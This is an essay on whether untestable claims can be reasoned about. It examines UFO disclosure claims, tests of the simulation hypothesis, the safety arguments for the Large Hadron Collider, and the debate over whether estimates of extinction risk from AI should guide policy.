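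Émile Kinley-Gauthier replied in Skeptic's *Why Shermer Misfires on The Age of Disclosure* that the alleged programmes exist to keep such things from the public, so we should expect to have no craft to examine. He added that the objects might appear mostly near military sites, or control who sees them.

This is a fair answer to Shermer's inference from missing evidence, but it can't support the claim, as with any alleged cover-up. If a secret programme would have a 95% chance of keeping its craft hidden until now, the fact that no craft has come to light multiplies the odds that the programme exists by 0.95, which is slight evidence against it.

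Kinley-Gauthier's positive evidence is testimony. In Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?*, Shermer asks how anyone knows about the programmes if they are so secret, and notes that many credible people have believed things that turned out to be false. Kinley-Gauthier replies in Skeptic's *What Would Falsify “There’s Nothing There”?* that people leak secrets. David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, took his allegations to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who found his complaint "credible and urgent". Kinley-Gauthier thinks ordinary gullibility can't explain why several witnesses with security clearances agree and why oversight bodies took them seriously.

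This makes it more likely that Grusch is sincere. But several witnesses provide much better evidence than one only if they got their information independently. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates such reports, concluded in 2024 that the claims about alien craft came largely from people repeating one another.

Kinley-Gauthier says he would quickly become less confident if investigators with access to every secret compartment tested the allegations and explained how they had arisen, which is the kind of commitment Popper asked for. However, he dismisses AARO's inquiry because it examined only what it could access. The law allows AARO to receive relevant information at any level of classification, but that doesn't guarantee that everyone hands it over. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts as full access, he could give the same reason for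 rejecting any other inquiry that found nothing.

He also claims less than people in the film, who say that nonhuman visitors are real and present. He says only that American security agencies seem to face a claim about anomalous technology that they can't easily dismiss as error, hoax or folklore. That could be true even if no alien has ever come here.

### What officials reported in 2026

AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026, covers 319 new reports. AARO resolved 370 cases during the year, including older ones, and attributed all of them to ordinary causes. Most were satellites reflecting sunlight, and others included balloons, birds and a man with a jet pack. AARO archived 191 of the new reports because they contained too little data to assess. It also said there was no evidence that the government or any company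 had ever captured material from an unidentified object.

The archived reports are weak evidence either way, because a blurred light looks much the same whether it was a balloon or a spacecraft. The resolved cases suggest that many of the unresolved ones also have ordinary explanations, but they don't prove it, because the strangest cases might also be the hardest to resolve.

Since May 2026 the government has also been publishing files on cases it couldn't resolve. The Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026) explains that "unresolved" means only that officials couldn't determine what the object was, sometimes for lack of data. In the October release, two federal agents describe a black triangle rising above a ridge in the western United States. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon UFO Files Detail FBI Agents' Report of Silent Black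 Triangle* (2026), the agents saw it for about three seconds in one document, while in another it hovered for roughly twenty. The release includes no radar track or video of the object.

Believers often respond to such findings by accusing officials of hiding evidence, and some of these accusations are specific enough to check. Public's *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video* criticizes AARO's director for saying there was no video of a 2023 incident, although a witness had said one existed. Finding the video would show that AARO was wrong about it.

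### Betting on disclosure

Shermer has bet the astronomer Avi Loeb $1,000 that nobody will confirm alien visitors by 31 December 2030. Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm by then that someone has discovered alien technology in the form of UFOs or other interstellar objects, or an alien life form on Earth. The money goes to the foundation behind Loeb's research project whoever wins, so they are mainly risking their reputations.

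The deadline makes the prediction falsifiable, but the prediction is about what scientific organisations will announce. Loeb would lose the bet if alien visitors stayed hidden until 2031, and a radio signal from another star wouldn't win it for him. Skeptic acknowledges that a win for Shermer wouldn't show that we are alone, only that people have probably exaggerated claims of contact.

The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson made a bet without a deadline. According to Econlib (2021), Hanson paid Caplan $10 at the start. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited the Earth during their lifetimes, he will pay Hanson $10,000, plus 5% for each year since 2021. Hanson could win at any time, but Caplan can't be sure of keeping the $10 until one of them dies.

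## Whether the simulation hypothesis can be tested

Unlike radio astronomers, researchers testing the simulation hypothesis don't know what kind of signal to look for, because nobody knows what a simulated world would look like from the inside. The main case for the simulation hypothesis therefore comes from an argument about the future of computing.

### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the argument in 2003. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" if, among other things, it has enough computing power to simulate its own history in detail, including the conscious people in it. Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

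1. Humanity is very likely to die out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

He reaches this conclusion by counting people. Let p be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, q the fraction of those that simulate their history, and n the average number of simulations each of them runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains the same number of people, the share of people who live in simulations is:

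pqn / (pqn + 1)

If one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman (p), one in 100 of those runs simulations (q), and each runs a million (n), then pqn is 100 and about 99% of people live in simulations. Bostrom thinks posthuman computers would be powerful enough to make n enormous. The share of people living in simulations can then be small only if p is close to zero, which is roughly the first proposition, or if q is close to zero, which is the second.

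Bostrom gets from this share to our own chances by assuming that we should reason as if we were random members of the whole group. For example, a hotel might have 100 identical windowless rooms, 99 in the basement and one on the top floor, each with a guest who wakes up with no memory of arriving. If all the guests guess that they are in the basement, 99 of them will be right. Similarly, if nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation and nobody can tell from the inside, nearly everyone who guesses "simulation" will be right.

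The comparison works only if simulated people have experiences. In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe argues that nobody could live inside a digital simulation, because a simulation of a thing is only a process in a computer, not another example of the thing. If he is right, anyone who is conscious can rule out being simulated. Philosophers still disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and the simulation argument does not help settle the question.

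Critics also say that the argument undermines itself. Its evidence about what computers can do comes from the world we see, and if that world is a simulation, we may be unable to infer anything from it about the world outside. Bostrom replies that if we live in a simulation, the third proposition is true, and if we don't, the evidence about computers is genuine and the counting argument still applies. This is a good reply because he is defending only the claim that at least one of the three propositions is true.

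People can accept the argument and still reject the simulation hypothesis by accepting one of the other propositions. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a figure. He says many people tell him that the argument is sound and that the true proposition is obvious, but they disagree about which one it is.

### Bostrom's answer to the charge

Bostrom says the hypothesis is testable because observations could make it more or less probable. If we discovered that nearly every advanced civilisation destroys itself, the first proposition would become more probable and the other two less probable. If humanity approached the limits of technology without meeting great danger, the reverse would happen.

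For example, suppose that exactly one of the propositions is true, that each starts with a probability of one third, and that such a safe passage is twice as likely if the first proposition is false as if it is true. After the safe passage, the probability of the first proposition would fall to 20%, and the probability of each of the others would rise to 40%. The probability that we live in a simulation would therefore have increased even though no one had found direct evidence of simulators.

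This answers critics who say that evidence can't bear on the hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis strictly falsifiable, because someone else might be simulating us even if humanity were about to die out. The evidence also bears on the hypothesis only through the simulation argument, so it wouldn't persuade someone who agrees with McCabe that computers can't be conscious.

### Looking for a grid

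More direct tests look for traces of the simulation itself. They can succeed only if the simulation has flaws that its inhabitants could detect. Some people claim to have seen glitches, but Bostrom doubts these reports because people would sometimes hallucinate, misremember and lie whether or not they lived in a simulation.

Physicists have looked for a more reliable sign. They already simulate tiny regions of space, a few femtometres across (a proton is between one and two femtometres wide), to study the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Their computers can't keep track of every point in space, so they use a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would see if someone had simulated our whole universe this way, on a cubic grid.

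Particles also behave as waves, and the more energy a particle has, the shorter its wavelength. A grid can't represent a wave shorter than two steps, just as a row of light bulbs can't show stripes narrower than one bulb. The grid would therefore limit how much energy a particle could have, and a finer grid would allow more. The points of a cubic grid are also closer together along the edges of the cubes than along the diagonals, so the energy of a very fast particle would depend slightly on its direction.

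The best place to look for these effects is in cosmic rays, which include the most energetic particles ever detected. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), protons with more than about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe and lose energy. Cosmic rays do become much rarer at around this energy. If a coarse grid were responsible for the drop, the most energetic rays would form a cubic pattern across the sky. If the grid were much finer, the collisions would leave the rays with too little energy to reveal it.

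Beane and colleagues calculated that the points of any such grid must be no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. A coarser grid would cut off cosmic rays at a lower energy than astronomers observe. Precise measurements of electrons and muons gave limits at least 100 times weaker.

This result refutes one kind of simulation hypothesis but leaves others open, because Beane and colleagues assumed that the simulators used an early, crude method. Physicists already know how to correct for many effects of the grid, and Beane and colleagues thought that only the earliest simulations of a universe would lack such corrections. They still hoped that simulators with finite resources would have to leave some gap between grid points, which people inside the simulation might one day detect.

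Bostrom doubts there is a grid to find, because covering the whole universe with one would waste a huge amount of computing power. In the simulations of nuclear forces that Beane and colleagues examined, halving the distance between grid points takes about 64 times as much computing power. Bostrom expects simulators to fill in details only where someone is looking, as many computer games do.

Finding a cubic pattern would be strong evidence of a grid, but space might consist of separate points without anyone having built it. We would need some further reason to think that the grid was part of a computer simulation.

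*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin et al., 2019) reports another experiment, which looked for signs of the simulators' hardware. Cosmic rays sometimes cause errors in a computer's memory by changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If the errors in our computers came from radiation striking the simulators' machine, the location of our computers would not affect how often they occurred. The experimenter moved a computer into an underground bunker, and the errors became much less frequent, so ordinary radiation in our world causes them. This result counts only against simulators whose machine makes errors that show up as errors in our computers, and there was already little reason to expect such simulators.

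### Perfect simulations

No experiment of this kind could detect a perfect simulation. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that we could never refute the hypothesis that we live in one, and doesn't regard it as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. But he thinks it is a meaningful claim about our world and might be true. He also thinks that trees and tables in a simulation would be real, though they would ultimately be made of bits in a computer.

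Imagining a simulation from outside shows why such a claim has meaning. Suppose programmers build a perfect simulation containing two philosophers, one who says that their world is a simulation and one who denies it. The programmers know that the first philosopher is right, although neither philosopher can ever show it. We might be in the same situation.

*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) objects that if we can't distinguish reality from a simulated universe, the two are identical, appealing to Leibniz's principle that things with all the same properties are one and the same thing. But the principle covers all the properties things have, including those no one can detect. A simulated world has at least one property that an unsimulated world lacks, since someone could end it by switching off a computer.

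Turchin and colleagues add that a simulation with no detectable flaw today might not stay that way, because its owners could reveal themselves or end it at any time. This is true of most simulations that people imagine, but Chalmers's defence is still needed for one whose owners will never interfere.

Chalmers's defence shows that the hypothesis could be true, but not that it is probable. Its probability depends entirely on the prior odds, as with the card that burned before anyone saw it.

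### What the critics require

The astronomer Avi Loeb sets a stricter standard in The Debrief's *Are We Living in a Simulation?* He writes that a conjecture must be falsifiable to be scientifically credible, and that the simulation hypothesis has no testable content unless its supporters describe the reality outside the simulation. He would reconsider if someone discovered that space is pixelated or that the program has a bug.

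Those discoveries would support the hypothesis, not refute it. Loeb has described how his own view, that we don't live in a simulation, could turn out to be wrong. His view is falsifiable and the opposite view isn't, but the same was true of "All swans are white" and its denial.

Loeb also gives a reason that does bear on whether the hypothesis is true. The observable universe contains many planets that we can't see, and he thinks simulating them would waste a lot of memory. This would be good evidence against a simulation that computes every planet in full, but not against one that computes only what someone is observing.

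Sabine Hossenfelder questions how a simulation could leave things out. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports her argument that Bostrom takes it for granted that a program could reproduce our observations without following the known laws of physics. Attempts to reproduce those laws with a step-by-step program usually conflict with Einstein's theories of relativity. Physicists have looked for signs that nature works in steps and have found none.

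She adds that small details affect large events. Climate models can't compute anything smaller than tens of kilometres, so climate scientists have to approximate smaller processes, and they need real observations to check the approximations. Simulators without an original to copy would have nothing to check theirs against. They would also need a program that could predict what conscious people were about to look at and fill it in without creating inconsistencies.

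Bostrom answers that superintelligent programs could invent details as needed. Since the simulated brains would be part of the program, the simulators could see where people were about to look. If someone still noticed a mistake, the simulators could restart from an earlier point. This is possible as far as anyone knows, but Bostrom hasn't described a program that could do it. Hossenfelder's objection is a good reason to expect simulations to be harder, and therefore perhaps rarer, than he suggests.

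### Kipping's calculation

Some supporters of the hypothesis sound very sure of it. Elon Musk has said that the chance we live in "base reality", the world that isn't a simulation, is one in billions. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping replies that such figures are based on the assumption that somebody runs the simulations.

Kipping compares the hypothesis that somebody runs simulations of conscious people (S) with the hypothesis that nobody ever does, because they can't or don't want to (P). If S is true, there are N simulated realities and one base reality, so the chance that ours is simulated is N/(N + 1). If P is true, the chance is zero.

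The only evidence Kipping uses at first is that we are conscious and live in some kind of reality. He treats this as certain under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them. He then gives S and P a prior probability of one half each. The probability that we live in a simulation is:

½ × N/(N + 1) + ½ × 0 = N / (2(N + 1))

With nine simulations this is 45%. With a billion it is very slightly less than 50%, and it can never reach 50%.

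We also know that we haven't yet created such simulations ourselves, but this barely changes the odds between S and P. If S is true and each civilisation that runs simulations runs 1,000, then only about one reality in 1,000 contains a civilisation that has done so. Our lack of simulations is therefore almost as likely under S as under P.

If we created conscious simulated people, P would be false and the probability that we live in a simulation would rise dramatically. Suppose there were a billion simulated realities, and each civilisation that ran simulations ran 1,000 of them. Then about a million realities would contain such a civilisation, and only one of those would be the base reality, so the chance that it was ours would be about one in a million. The claim that nobody will ever simulate a conscious person is falsifiable, and refuting it would give us strong evidence that we live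 in a simulation. But first people would have to agree that the simulated person was conscious.

The figure of 50% comes almost entirely from Kipping's choice of prior. For any prior, the probability that we live in a simulation is the prior probability of S multiplied by N/(N + 1). Giving each of Bostrom's three propositions a prior of one third leads to a probability just below one third, and a prior of 80% for S leads to one just below 80%. Kipping calls one half the most generous figure, and suggests that equal priors may favor S too much because it is the more complicated hypothesis. Still, his calculation shows that a huge number of possible simulations isn't enough to make us nearly certain that we live in one.

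Kipping's treatment of the evidence is also open to dispute. Some philosophers think your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. On their view, the odds of S against P should be multiplied by about N + 1, so with a billion simulations we would again be nearly certain that we are simulated. Other philosophers reject this rule because it would let people become almost certain that the universe is crowded without looking at it.

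The physicist David Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, doubts that such probabilities mean much. Nobody can check a probability that we live in a simulation the way people check a forecaster's probabilities against the weather. Wolpert also proves that universes of the kind he considers can't all have the same probability. A similar problem arises with the whole numbers. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but the total is infinite if each number has the same positive probability, and zero if each has a probability of zero. Kipping avoids this problem by assuming that the number of simulations is finite, but nobody can check his answer either.

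### The energy a simulation would need

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) that physics nearly rules the hypothesis out. Computers need energy to process information, so he estimated how much information a simulation would have to contain and how much energy that would take. He used the holographic principle, which says that the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area. The limit is about one bit per square Planck length (a Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres).

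Vazza found that simulating the whole visible universe in full detail would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating only the Earth in full detail would require turning all the stars in a typical globular cluster into energy to start the program, and about as much energy again for every step.

Vazza then considered a coarser simulation of the Earth. It would still have to be detailed enough to reproduce the very energetic neutrinos that the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects after they have travelled through the planet. Setting up this version would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but he calculated that running it fast enough would require an unattainable amount of computing power.

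Bostrom replies that the simulators don't need to simulate the whole Earth. The scientists at IceCube see data from their detectors, so the simulators could supply that data without calculating a neutrino's path through the planet. Bostrom had already proposed in 2003 that a simulation could leave out unobserved details, so he isn't changing the hypothesis to escape Vazza's result.

The simulators might also have different laws of physics, with far more energy or more efficient computing. Vazza concludes only that a universe with the same properties as ours couldn't simulate ours, and says that a very different one might. In a published commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown (2026) praise his calculation but say it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza (2026) stood by his result in a Mastodon post and joked that the two sides could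 go on forever accusing each other of missing the point.

Supposing that the simulators have different physics protects the simulation hypothesis but weakens the argument for it. Bostrom expects many simulations because of what we know about computers in our universe. If our physics made it impossible to simulate conscious people, simulators elsewhere might still exist, but we would have lost the main reason to think so. Vazza hasn't shown that our physics makes this impossible, because he didn't rule out the simulations Bostrom has in mind, which need less computing power.

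### Undecidable questions

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further and call the hypothesis logically impossible. They start from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They apply this to a future theory of quantum gravity, which they expect to explain where space and time come from. If such a theory worked by calculation alone, they argue, it would leave out some truths about the universe. They conclude that the universe must also depend on something that no algorithm can capture, and so can't be a simulation, since a simulation is an algorithm.

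*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), an independent paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, objects that a computer can run a program without being able to prove everything about it. Its example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on or off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can work out, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. But a cheap laptop can run the game, because it only needs to apply the rules at each step.

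Redden is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from Gödel's proof. Faizal and colleagues would need to show that nature does something no algorithm can do. As evidence, they cite physics problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy levels. But the proof about energy gaps concerns idealised, infinitely large materials, and nobody has seen a real object do something that a computer couldn't in principle calculate.

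Even if nature were not entirely algorithmic, people would have made only a finite number of observations of it, and a computer can reproduce any finite list of observations, if only by storing it. The simulators' universe might also contain machines that can do more than our computers. So Faizal and colleagues' argument would at most rule out an algorithm that reproduces all of nature exactly, and Bostrom's simulators would need much less than that.

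Wolpert defines what it means for one universe to simulate another without assuming that the two have the same laws of physics. He proves that if a computer could in principle carry out everything that happens in one universe, and another universe can contain any computer, the second can simulate the first. The disagreement depends on whether our universe meets the first condition. Faizal and colleagues deny that it does, and Wolpert's proof doesn't claim otherwise.

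He also proves that a universe meeting both conditions could simulate itself, so we might live in a simulation that we are running. There would then be two identical copies of each of us, and Wolpert thinks it would be meaningless to ask which copy was really us. His proofs establish only what is mathematically possible. They assume a computer that can always be given more memory, so they don't contradict Vazza's claim that a real computer would run out of energy. Wolpert thinks experiments can give only "partial answers" to whether we live in a simulation, because each has to assume something about the simulators' computer, such as that it is digital or that its program has bugs.

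### Whether testing could be dangerous

The philosopher Preston Greene argues that we shouldn't run such experiments even if they could work. Suppose the simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. No unsimulated civilisation could find proof that it was simulated, so if we found such proof, our history would stop resembling theirs. The simulation would lose its purpose, and the simulators might switch it off. If we found nothing, as we probably would, we would learn little, so Greene concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits.

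Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run an experiment that could give a clear answer. He thinks it is safe to discuss the simulation argument, because unsimulated people would think of it too and reach the same conclusions, so the simulated and unsimulated histories wouldn't diverge.

Turchin and colleagues describe a related warning from Greene to anyone who might run simulations. Suppose a woman simulates her own past and decides to end the simulation if its inhabitants start running simulations themselves. If she probably lives in a simulation too, her own simulators may have made the same decision, and by running her simulation she has given them a reason to end the one she lives in.

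Experiments would be dangerous only if the simulators wanted to keep us from learning that we are simulated but had left a flaw we could find. On Bostrom's account, they could fake the result of the experiment or make us forget it, which would be less wasteful than ending the simulation. We also don't know what they want. If they were studying how long civilisations take to discover the truth, refusing to run experiments would spoil their research.

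Greene's advice would also be hard to follow, because an experiment designed for another purpose could reveal the same flaw. Astronomers record the directions and energies of cosmic rays to find out where the rays come from, and the same measurements would show a cubic grid if one existed.

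## Whether scientific norms should limit reasoning about important untestable questions

Greene's advice covers only experiments. Someone could follow it and still believe we live in a simulation or write papers about the idea. A general rule against untestable claims could also be limited to certain areas, such as what people believe, what journals publish as science, how governments respond to possible dangers, or which research they fund. An editor can reject a paper about a possible disaster without denying that the disaster could happen, and a town can build a flood wall even though nobody knows when the next flood will come.

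### Eight billion mice

In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) gave the name "trans-scientific" to factual questions that people can put to science but that science can't answer. His main example was whether very small doses of radiation cause mutations.

Experiments with large doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about 1/200 as much, should raise the rate by half a per cent. It mattered whether this was true, because American rules at the time let nuclear plants expose groups of people nearby to an average of 170 millirems a year.

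Experimenters would need about 8 billion mice to detect such a small increase directly with 95% confidence, or 195 million with 60% confidence. A larger dose would help more, because doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of animals needed to about a quarter. Weinberg estimated that 10 million mice would be enough if the dose were about 30 times as large, but that experiment wouldn't measure the effect of the small dose.

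The figure of half a per cent also depends on the assumption that the effect of X-rays is proportional to the dose. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that at low doses the effect grows with the square of the dose. If that held up to 30 roentgens, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%.

He gives reactor accidents as another example. Engineers combined the failure rates of individual parts to estimate that the chance of a catastrophe was perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking this directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. The engineers also couldn't be sure they had thought of every way a reactor can fail.

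Claims about mutations and reactors are falsifiable in the strict sense, and only the cost prevents testing them. But Weinberg also counted questions of value as trans-scientific, such as which fields of research deserve the most money. A letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, sent to the journal that published his article, complained that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet.

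Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends rather than keep quiet about such questions, and that the public then had a right to join the argument. He thought the dispute over low doses would have been far more sensible if both sides had admitted at the start that science couldn't settle it.

### Judging a collider before switching it on

The survival of dense stars was only part of the evidence that CERN's Large Hadron Collider was safe. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) point out in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that the Earth has also survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider produces.

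This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, filled the gap with several arguments. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, many would carry an electric charge, and the charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived.

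That leaves black holes that are both stable and uncharged, which Giddings and Mangano thought very unlikely. Dense stars would stop even these. Any such black holes that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth before the Sun dies would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars known to be at least a billion years old. At each uncertain step they assumed the worst, for example that black holes grow as fast as possible inside the Earth but as slowly as possible inside a star. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk.

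A strict rule about testing would have prevented this work, as it would have prevented the calculations about the multiverse, but here it would also have left people with less information for a decision they had to make.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a different worry about the collider. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they give the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

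P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose that in a safety report, the estimated chance of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

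Serious flaws aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examined a safety study for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, which used about 30 steps to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year. With even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the study calculated.

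That study was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found the flaw when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the study's reassuring conclusion still looked right.

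This problem especially affects small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Hardly anyone can be that sure they have made no mistake.

The size of the correction depends on P(X|not-A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk would barely differ from the report's figure. An arithmetic error in Giddings and Mangano's work would be little reason to expect the Earth to disappear, especially since their other arguments would still hold. The collider has operated since then without incident, but this hardly helps distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, because an uneventful run was almost certain under either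 figure.

### What to believe when nobody knows

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that something will be fine because nobody can predict how it will go. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about AI. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction from AI was a distant possibility like every other imaginable future, and that people should go ahead with AI.

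Alexander looked for a better argument in what Cowen wrote. One possible argument is that AI probably won't kill everyone because no major invention has so far. Alexander replies that one could equally count the times a more intelligent species succeeded our ancestors, and he says the newcomers wiped out the earlier species each time. The danger is close to 0% by the first count and close to 100% by the second, so a person needs some other reason to prefer one count.

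Another candidate is to give every possible outcome an equal chance, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If extinction is one of a hundred, this gives it a 1% chance. Adding another hundred harmless outcomes to the list would halve that.

Alexander also rejects the rule that a danger has no chance of being real until someone proves it is. He recalls that early in 2020 doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. Häggström accused his "vulgopopperians" of the same mistake.

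Alexander's own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This has the same fault as counting outcomes, because three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a 50% chance. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, whether alarming or reassuring.

Cowen is right, though, that it is easier to describe how AI might destroy everything than how a complicated society would adapt to it, so people would probably hear persuasive stories of disaster even if the danger were small. That is a reason to give such stories less weight, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

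### What journals should publish

A norm of testability makes more sense for scientific journals, because readers rely on them to separate what researchers have checked from what they suspect. But a journal can require that separation and still publish some claims that nobody can test directly. The collider papers, for example, let readers check each calculation and see which parts rested on observation.

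In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called talk of extinction from AI "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted it with serious discussion of actual risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replies that leading AI researchers were among those giving the warnings, and that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss them so confidently. He doesn't claim that the warnings are right. The editors were worried that talk of future disasters distracts people from harm that AI already does, which is a reasonable concern but has no bearing on whether the disasters will happen.

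When Kovařík and his colleagues submitted their paper asking whether science could detect the danger from AI, arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, kept it on hold for about two months. The paper was then called *Existential Risk from AI: Invisible to Science?*. Kovařík joked that the delay must have some deeper meaning. Its cause isn't known, so the delay is no evidence that scientists suppress such work.

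### Whether governments should use the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of the chance that AI will kill everyone, but not to academics or companies making them. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a probability without good reasons behind it is not an adequate justification.

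They contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low estimate of the risk, but that estimate would apply to present AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

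That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million questions to identify the better forecaster with reasonable confidence using a standard score.

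Someone who asked only about rare events could do it much sooner. If the cautious forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, that would be suspicious, because the chance of that would be only about 5% if the 1% figures were right. But the main difficulty would remain, which is that someone good at forecasting other rare events may know nothing useful about superintelligence.

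Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, but in words such as "negligible", which different readers understand differently. Numbers also let people see opinions change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some newspapers were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but forecasts of a war that starts within weeks are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction by 2100.

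Stating probabilities as numbers also makes inconsistencies easier to notice, as one of Hickman's examples shows, apparently by accident. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 if AI helped attackers shut down the American power grid for a day. This person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening. Multiplying 1% by one in 1,000 gives one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's original figure. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and nobody could have noticed this if the person had only said "very unlikely".

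### A precaution that costs 3

Governments that refuse to estimate the chance of a disaster still rely on an estimate when they decide whether to guard against it. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costing 3 units would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 1%, the precaution lowers it to 0.5% and saves 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units on average, so it is worth buying. If the chance is only 0.1%, the precaution saves 0.5 units on average and is not worth buying.

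The precaution breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.6%. A government that considers only average costs and rejects the precaution is acting as if the chance were below 0.6%, even if its ministers say that nobody can know. Such a government would reject the precaution if it used the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, but take it if it used the median AI expert's 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that little supports either figure, but ignoring both doesn't tell the government what to do.

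Price thinks the burden of proof should fall on people who want to set a warning aside, because they would do much more damage if they were wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having so that they miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the other side, saying that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify the probabilities they use.

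The calculation in the example already includes both concerns. Price's is the disaster's cost of 1,000, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is the precaution's cost of 3. If the disaster would cost 10,000 instead, the precaution is worth buying at any chance of disaster above 0.06%. If the precaution costs 30 instead, a disaster costing 1,000 must be at least 6% likely to justify it. These costs determine how probable a danger must be before people should act, but they don't affect how probable it is.

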